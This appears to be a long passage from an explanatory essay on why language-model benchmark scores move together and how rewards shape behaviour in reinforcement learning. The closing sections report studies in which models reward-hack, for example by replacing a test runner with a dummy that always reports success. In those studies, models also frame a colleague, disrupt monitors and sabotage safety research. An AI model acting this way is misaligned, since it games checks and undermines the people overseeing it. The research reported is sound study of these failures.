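Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what one of these smaller differences might be. The first component of Epoch's data captured about half the variance, less than in the other surveys, probably in part because the benchmarks were more varied. Models scored high on the second component if they did well as agents, for example operating a computer, doing office work at a simulated company or building a factory in a video game. They scored low if they did well on vision tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A colleague of the author recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic, and the five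 lowest-scoring all came from OpenAI.

This component's largest positive weights are on agentic tasks, not on coding as such, though people sometimes describe it as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. It was also only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it. The paper predicted scores from one overall capability number per model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

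Krakauer suggests that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained for long reasoning arrived. But the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer says the result is not statistically confirmed. Some of these benchmarks were also close to saturation by then. When every model scores above 90%, the small differences between them are mostly noise, so correlations between benchmarks fall even if the underlying abilities are still correlated.

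### How separate skills can produce one factor

A strong general factor doesn't contradict the evidence that different abilities rely on partly separate neurons. To see why, suppose there are nine independent skills and all models learn them in the same order, as in the quantization model. A grammar test uses skills 1, 4 and 7, an arithmetic test uses 2, 5 and 8, and a coding test uses 3, 6 and 9, so no two tests have a skill in common. A model's score on each test is the fraction of that test's skills it has learned.

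| | Skills learned | Grammar | Arithmetic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 to 2 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Medium model | 1 to 5 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Large model | 1 to 8 | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Every score rises by a third from each model to the next, so the correlations between the tests are all 1 and a single factor accounts for 100% of the variance. But deleting skills 3 and 6 from the large model would reduce its coding score to zero without affecting grammar or arithmetic. The single factor doesn't rule this out, because it describes differences between models rather than how any one model works inside.

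We can now add a model trained mainly on code, which has learned skills 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9. It has as many skills as the medium model, but it scores 33% on grammar, 33% on arithmetic and 100% on coding. The correlation between coding and each of the other tests falls from 1 to 0.13, and the first component accounts for only 68% of the variance. A single developer with different priorities can therefore produce a second component like the one in Epoch's data.

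There is some evidence that real models resemble this example. The checkpoint studies found that models from different families learned simple and composite tasks in broadly the same order. Kearns's three factors also begin to rise one after another as model size increases. The first covers counting, simple formulas and recognising sentiment, the second covers sarcasm and everyday causal judgement, and the third covers problems that require tracking a changing situation.

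Model size alone doesn't determine a model's place on the list. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicts, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the remaining correlation could come from longer training and better data, which also help a model learn more skills, or from an ability common to all the tasks.

Psychologists have argued about the same ambiguity for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor as a statistical regularity and as a cause. Spearman believed in a single "mental energy", but Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor also arises if different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. The example with nine skills goes further than Thomson's, because a common order of learning is enough to produce a general factor even when the tests don't overlap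 at all.

Epoch AI frames the question for language models as a choice between two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on every task, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and all of them improve because developers work on each one to satisfy their customers. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. The ordered list is a third possibility, because ordinary text could teach many separate skills at once without developers working on each one.

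A better test would check whether scores still followed the general factor on a benchmark for something so unusual that no developer had trained for it. Epoch suggests this too, but points out that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Researchers who train their own models could remove all examples of one skill from the data and see whether that skill still improved along with the others. If it did, that would be strong evidence against the ordered list of independent skills.

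### Overlapping tests and related models

Factor analysis normally treats each model as a separate subject, like a person taking a test. But many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. Adding nine near-copies of the code model to the four models in the last example would lower the correlation between coding and grammar from 0.13 to −0.38. Hardy and colleagues found that information about who had submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did.

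The tests aren't independent either. Benchmarks can share material or question formats, and Hardy and colleagues found groups of questions whose answers were still related after they accounted for the factors. Each additional test of the same thing makes the factor behind it look larger. Developers also try to improve on all the popular benchmarks, so scores rise together for a reason that has no parallel in human testing.

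Correlations between benchmark scores also depend on the range of release dates in a survey. Epoch AI warns that models released many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. A survey that includes both GPT-2 and a model from 2025 will therefore show high correlations, even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths. Figures such as 50%, 75% and 90% depend on the models and tests in each survey, so they are not estimates of one fixed property of language models. The finding that most scores rise together is much more reliable, because it recurs across surveys with different tests and methods.

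### Predicting errors from the training objective

A model's position on a general factor does little to predict which questions of equal difficulty it will get wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, whose cipher results appeared at the start, McCoy and colleagues tried to predict this from the training objective. They predicted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do better when the task is common in internet text, when the correct answer is probable text, and when the question itself is probable text. They tested these predictions on 11 tasks.

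Bayes' rule suggests why a model should do better when the correct answer is a probable one, even if only one answer is correct. Suppose a model decodes a cipher imperfectly, so that the coded letters seem to fit the correct message ten times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong message is 100 times as common in text, the combined odds favour it by ten to one. A program that decoded every letter exactly would not need information about how common each message is, but next-token training rewards a model for using it whenever the calculation leaves any doubt.

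Some of GPT-4's errors looked like this. When asked to decode a sentence by shifting each letter back 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". The answer was fluent English but almost entirely wrong. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence perfectly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12 because people use it to hide spoilers and jokes.

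The other tasks showed similar effects. GPT-4 translated sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy, and into a rare version with 23%. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made an error when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The probability of the question also affected accuracy, but less than the probability of the answer did. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, it got 21% of probable sentences right and 11% of improbable ones.

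The predictions concerned only the direction of each effect, and nothing in the argument says whether a gap should be 5 points or 40.

In a later test, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had GPT-4 write out its reasoning letter by letter. Its accuracy on single words averaged 32% across 25 shifts, whereas with ordinary prompts it was zero for most shifts. The paper lists the probability of the answer, memorisation and errors in the reasoning steps among the influences on performance.

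Training for reasoning did not shrink the effect of improbable answers. In the cipher results given at the start, o1 did far better than GPT-4 on both probable and improbable messages, but its gap between the two was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

These figures are too old to apply to the models of 2025 and 2026, and the same tests may not work on them. A model that decodes every message correctly can't show an effect of probability on accuracy, even if probability affects its internal processing. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose tasks where the models made errors. Repeating the test on a stronger model would require harder tasks.

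The form of a task still mattered in 2025. Haznitrama and colleagues had GPT-5 search for hidden tokens in a grid of boxes, and its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when they included a text description that added no information to the picture. This is a different effect, because the probability of the answer stayed the same. But here too, the model's accuracy depended on something that should not have mattered, and more reasoning training had not removed that dependence.

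### Forecasting one ability from the others

If most scores rise together, it should be possible to forecast one of them from the rest. Ho and colleagues do this by giving each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model half a unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI publishes curves like this, which convert its overall capability index into an expected score on each benchmark.

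Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers calculated these percentages from the same scores they used in the fit, so they show how well one number summarises the data, not how well it predicts new scores.

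A stricter test used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The researchers fitted the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the others. Capability explained 85% of the variation. A science benchmark called GPQA Diamond explained 75% by itself, and the median for single benchmarks was 62%, so combining many tests improved the prediction.

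They also extrapolated the trend in capability to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast can't be tested until then, and it assumes that the trend and its relationship to time horizons will both continue far beyond the tasks used to measure them.

Kearns tested forecasts of single abilities more directly. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those capabilities and scores on the remaining subtask, using the 80% of models that did worst on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table compares three methods by mean squared error on the transformed scale, where lower is better.

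| Subtask to predict | Kearns's factors | Principal components | Model size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Logical deduction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| Order of adjectives | 2.47 | 2.34 | 4.39 |
| Web of lies | 4.84 | 5.50 | 7.08 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.88 | 10.09 | 25.29 |
| Average of all 19 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 3.56 |

Other abilities were much better predictors than model size, but the difference between Kearns's factors and principal components was not statistically significant. Two subtasks, web of lies and temporal sequences, accounted for almost half of the total error of Kearns's method. In web of lies, the model must work out whether the last person in a chain is telling the truth, given what each person says about the one before. In temporal sequences, it must work out when someone was free to go somewhere, given where others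 saw them during the day. Scores on the penguin questions were easy to predict, probably because another subtask has very similar questions about coloured objects.

The worst errors may come from abilities that most models have barely begun to learn. Web of lies has 250 questions with two possible answers, so a model that guesses will score about 50%, give or take 3 points. A model that can solve 5% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 52.5%, which is within that margin. The scores of weaker models therefore give almost no information about where the curve will start to rise or how steep it will be. Ho and colleagues see the same problem with new benchmarks that nearly every model fails, and suspect that their formula overestimates how difficult these are.

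This difficulty also affects forecasts from the training loss. The studies described at the start found that, within a conventional recipe, models with the same loss tend to have similar scores, so a developer can estimate many of a new model's scores from its loss. But if an ability stays at chance until the loss falls below that of every existing model, a curve fitted to existing models can't be used to predict when the ability will appear. And if some runs of the same recipe succeed while others fail, as in the addition experiments, a correct forecast of the average score may not match the score of any actual model.

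## How one reward produces several behaviours in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains a network to increase a single number, the expected reward, but it gives the network much less information than next-token prediction does. A text supplies the correct next token at every position, while a reward only scores what the network (called an agent in this setting) did, without showing what other actions would have earned. The agent's own choices also determine which situations it learns from.

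### What a policy-gradient update reinforces

An agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The simplest policy-gradient method lets the agent act for one episode, adds up the reward $R$, and changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, R \sum_t \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving the weights along the gradient of $\ln \pi$ makes an action more probable. An episode with a reward of 1 therefore strengthens each of its actions, including detours and mistakes, in the situation where the agent took it. Over many episodes, useful actions are strengthened more because they precede reward more often. The formula has no term for why an action worked, and the update changes behaviour in unvisited situations only through the weights they share with visited ones.

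Many methods for language models are group-relative, which means they sample several answers to the same prompt and replace $R$ with the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average. If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful answers count as +0.75 and the others as −0.25. If all eight get the same reward, the differences are zero and the weights don't change. Such training can only strengthen behaviour that some of the samples already show.

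Two different habits can earn the same reward. For example, a robot might train in two rooms, each with a fork where it has to turn left or right. In the first room, the walls are blue, a lamp hangs on the left, and turning left earns a reward of 1. In the second, the walls are red, the lamp hangs on the right, and turning right earns a reward of 1. The robot can learn to follow the lamp, or to turn left at blue walls and right at red ones.

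Let $x_{\text{lamp}}$ be +1 if the lamp is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and let $x_{\text{wall}}$ be +1 if the walls are blue and −1 if they are red. The robot turns left with probability $\sigma(u\,x_{\text{lamp}} + v\,x_{\text{wall}})$. The two inputs are equal in both training rooms, so every update changes $u$ and $v$ by the same amount and $u - v$ stays constant. The new room in the last column has blue walls and a lamp on the right.

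| Starting weights $u$, $v$ | After training | Correct turns in training rooms | Follows the lamp in the new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1 | 2.1, 1.9 | 98% | 55% |
| 0.1, 1.1 | 1.5, 2.5 | 98% | 27% |
| 0, 0, with a lamp signal three times as strong | 1.2, 0.4 | 98% | 96% |

All three robots do equally well on their reward, so this is another case of underspecification, with a reward in place of a loss. In the first two rows, the starting weights determine what happens in the new room, and longer training would not change the result. In the third, the stronger signal produces larger updates, so the robot learns the lamp habit even though the reward doesn't favour it.

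### A succession of strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a 2019 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a well-known case of one reward leading to many behaviours. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using the objects.

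The seekers first learned to chase and the hiders to run away. The hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. In response, the hiders locked the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers eventually learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which surprised the researchers. The hiders then began locking the boxes too.

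The reward rule stayed the same throughout, but the actions that earned the reward changed. A shelter that protected the hiders perfectly became nearly useless once the seekers could use ramps. Each new strategy changed the other team's training data, whereas an agent without an opponent might have stopped at the first strategy that worked. The stages in a language model's training have a different cause, because the data are fixed.

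### The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the main experiment of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

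The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. In the new levels, the agent still avoids enemies and jumps over obstacles, but it uses these skills for something other than the intended goal. If the agent had died on the way, that would have been a capability failure instead.

The misgeneralization became less common as the coin's position varied more in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it elsewhere too. The robot would also misgeneralize less if its training included rooms where the lamp and the walls gave conflicting cues, because updates in those rooms would push $u$ and $v$ in opposite directions.

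The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. A second agent kept learning on the new levels without any information about reward. It went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent got stuck, so the original reward had not fully determined the goal, and further experience could settle it.

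### Shard theory

The CoinRun results suggest that the agent learned one wrong goal. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first developed as an account of human values, proposes that training usually produces several goals at once. The overview *Shard Theory* describes the research programme's aim as explaining how the rewards an agent received relate to the values it learned.

Shard theory starts from the premise that reward acts on the computations that came before it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. For policy gradients, this premise just describes the update formula.

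Shard theory also assumes that a strengthened computation depends on its context. According to LessWrong's page on the theory, the computation becomes more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. A shard is a contextual influence on decisions of this kind. Because rewards arrive in many contexts, an agent should end up with many shards, and its behaviour should depend on which of them are active. How far this holds is an empirical question, because a network could instead connect all its rewarded situations to one general computation.

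The most speculative premise is that shards in large networks can become sophisticated enough to bargain with one another. Supporters suggest this could explain why people act against their better judgement, or change their values after reflecting on them.

A simple formal version treats each shard as a set of bids for actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \text{softmax}_a\!\left(\sum_i c_i(s)\, b_i(s, a)\right)$$

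Here $b_i(s,a)$ is how strongly shard $i$ favours action $a$, and $c_i(s)$ is how active the shard is in situation $s$. Suppose one shard in a maze-solving agent bids 2 for a left turn towards cheese, and another bids 2 for a right turn towards a corner. If the cheese is near and the activations are 0.9 and 0.4, the totals are 1.8 for left and 0.8 for right, so the agent turns left 73% of the time. If the cheese is far away and the cheese shard's activation drops to 0.2, the agent turns left 40% of the time.

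The formula alone can't be wrong, because a single shard that is always active and bids the logarithm of each action's probability can reproduce any policy. It becomes a testable claim only if the shards are few, are active in different contexts, and correspond to identifiable parts of the network.

The main objection is that training may merge the shards into one pursuit. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope discussed whether a superhuman AI would be a ruthless, coherent optimiser or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". When a new task appears, an existing shard can expand to handle it, or a new shard can form while the old one becomes less active. If existing shards usually expand, one of them may end up controlling everything. This is plausible because, in Saxe and colleagues' race between pathways, a pathway that serves more tasks learns faster. When two shards bid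 for different actions, training also tends to weaken the one that loses reward.

That pressure exists only where the shards conflict during training. Once they all earn nearly the full reward in the situations the agent visits, the gradient is close to zero and training no longer pushes them to merge, just as nothing forced the robot to choose between the lamp and the walls. How much they merge should therefore depend on how often training brings them into conflict, and a general argument for or against coherence can't settle that.

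### Two destinations in one maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for such tendencies in an agent with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the same network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

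The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes with a junction where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They tried to predict its choice from three distances, two between the junction and the cheese and one between the cheese and the corner. They were right in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so using the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors. The choice clearly depends on context, but the distances don't explain most of the simple guess's errors.

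Straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict the agent's choice after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. An agent that chose based only on route length would ignore straight-line distance, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to activate the agent's pursuit of it. The findings were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different areas.

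About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations that roughly map onto the maze) were active where the cheese was. The researchers replaced these activations with ones from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

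The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network to a high value, which often made it walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The average probability of moving along a direct path to a chosen square, adjusted for the path's length, was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

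This is good evidence that reward can train one network to pursue two destinations, and that researchers can edit the network's representation of one of them. It is weaker evidence that the network contains two shards. Mini and colleagues identified circuits only for the cheese, so they could not show that separate circuits pursue the corner. A single planner that adds up the attractions of both places, discounted for distance, could make much the same choices.

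### Three seeds under the same reward

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The model wrote out its reasoning first, but the reward depended only on whether the final decision was correct. They then measured how much the decision depended on the content of the reasoning, and the result varied so much between seeds that its sign changed.

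They cut the reasoning off halfway and counted how many decisions changed. Removing text can disturb the model whatever its content, so they also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. In the original model, cutting the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions and filler changed 40.3%. This difference of 12.6 percentage points indicates that the first half of the reasoning carried useful information. A negative difference would mean that filler preserved more of the original decisions than the first half of the reasoning did.

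| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decision, with a bonus for depending on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Each run's result was statistically significant by itself, with a p-value of 0.0015 for the negative one. But this test only shows that the result would hold for more conversations with the same trained model. Each row has only three observations of the reward's effect, one per seed. In the first row, they average 0.03, with a standard 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.26. The bonus might have made the runs more consistent, but three seeds are too few to establish that either. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers should compare rewards across runs and not across test questions.

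The group-relative method may have contributed to the variation between seeds. At first, all the sampled answers earned the same reward in about 15 of 16 groups, so the model learned from only a few prompts, and chance partly determined which ones. More varied sampling reduced this to about 3 of 16 groups, but the decisions did not improve. The researchers did not test whether more varied sampling also made the seeds more alike.

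### Whether learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. A model that learns to do this could learn only that trick, or its behaviour could also change on tasks unrelated to programming. Researchers call such a broad change emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a narrower effect in OpenAI's o3-mini. During training, deception about tool use became more common in a model that was learning to hack its reward and less common in a comparison model.

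Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four models with 7 to 120 billion weights and programming problems with three built-in loopholes. Some models received a prompt that described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them. Others learned about the loopholes from roughly 70,000 artificial documents before reinforcement learning began.

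With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With the documents alone, only the two Olmo models did. The table shows how these models behaved afterwards on unrelated tests. In one, an assistant can gain influence by framing a colleague for a violation, and in another, it can sabotage a system that would monitor it.

| Model | Average over all tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor |
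|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The models cheated consistently, but the effects on their other behaviour varied. One test accounted for most of the increase in misalignment, and its result differed by 26 percentage points between two seeds of the smaller model, Olmo 7B. This model also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers closed the loopholes, so its high scores are harder to attribute to cheating. The larger model was significantly more misaligned with the loopholes open than with them closed.

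Olmo 32B still cheated when trained with a strong penalty for moving too far from the original model, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Golechha and colleagues saw less misalignment in these runs.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat led to almost no other misaligned behaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wider range of programming environments without telling them about any loopholes. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, which it had also done before training.

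The cheating carried over to new environments, but unevenly. In a maze task, the model seldom looked for the file containing the reward function, though it found and exploited it the few times it did look. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward or a malicious character. This is close to what shard theory predicts, but they did not examine the networks' internals, and they acknowledge that longer training might have produced something more general.

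Jose and Stastny (2026) give the clearest evidence, in *Shallow Beliefs*, that the reward alone doesn't determine the spread of behaviours. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which reward cheating over honest solutions. As the model learned to cheat, its scores on a set of misalignment tests rose. The scores didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

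In another condition, which used a technique called inoculation prompting, the prompt said that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was acceptable. These models also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on the misalignment evaluations as models that had never cheated. The reward was the same in both conditions, so the prompt must have caused the difference. A plausible explanation is that an update strengthens whatever tendencies produced the rewarded action. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can cheat simply by following instructions. Otherwise, cheating involves ignoring what the developers want, and that tendency may also affect other tasks.

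Other results don't fit this explanation as well. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in the UK team's experiments. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, telling a model partway through training that cheating was evil. The explanation predicts that continued cheating would then cause more misalignment, but it caused none. The model was already cheating habitually by then and never mentioned the warning in its reasoning, so it may have had little influence.

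Differences between the environments could also matter. A model that can use one trick everywhere might learn to cheat in general, whereas one that needs many tricks might learn each separately. This fits the difference between Yudelson and Ivanov's results in varied environments and those of others, who found some spread in simpler ones. It fits Anthropic's result less well, since Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied. GPT-OSS and Kimi can also become broadly misaligned, as both did when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour instead of using rewards.

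Published results may overstate how often learning to cheat changes unrelated behaviour. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several earlier attempts to produce the effect failed and were never published. The current evidence supports saying that the effect can occur, but not that it usually does.

### When the objective itself changes

Under a single fixed reward, training never discourages either habit. Suppose the developers reverse the reward halfway through training, so that the robot is now rewarded for turning away from the lamp. If training follows the average gradient exactly, the second half returns the weights to their starting values. The final behaviour then depends on when the developers switch the reward, as well as on the two rewards.

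If, however, a sign in each room shows which reward applies, the robot can use separate weights for the two signs and keep both habits, even though each would earn nothing under the other reward. Habits can keep conflicting in this way only if the objective changes. With one fixed reward, training pushes against any habit that loses reward in the situations the robot visits, so different habits last together only if they earn about the same or apply in different situations.

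Language models are trained on several objectives in sequence, and an earlier one can affect what a later one produces. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026), models learned reward hacking when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning data consisted of cheating examples. Reinforcement learning then amplified the hacking and spread it beyond the original task. A group-relative update can't strengthen an answer that the model never samples, so even a rare habit from an earlier phase can determine which behaviours the reward strengthens.

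Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 19,000 artificial documents claiming that models which cheat prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the flawed tests. Neither phase had much effect alone, but a model that went through both gave consequentialist answers much more often, although the reward had nothing to do with ethics.

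The same method failed when the documents contradicted an association the model probably already had. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the misalignment scale in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of these sizes, the real one gave the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

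Part of the difference was present before reinforcement learning, mainly in the test with the monitor. Without that test, the difference between the two groups was still significant (p = 0.016). The model's statements about cheating after the first phase were therefore a poor guide to the reward's effect in the second. The study used one model and only about 200 million tokens of documents, so a larger or better-designed collection might have worked.
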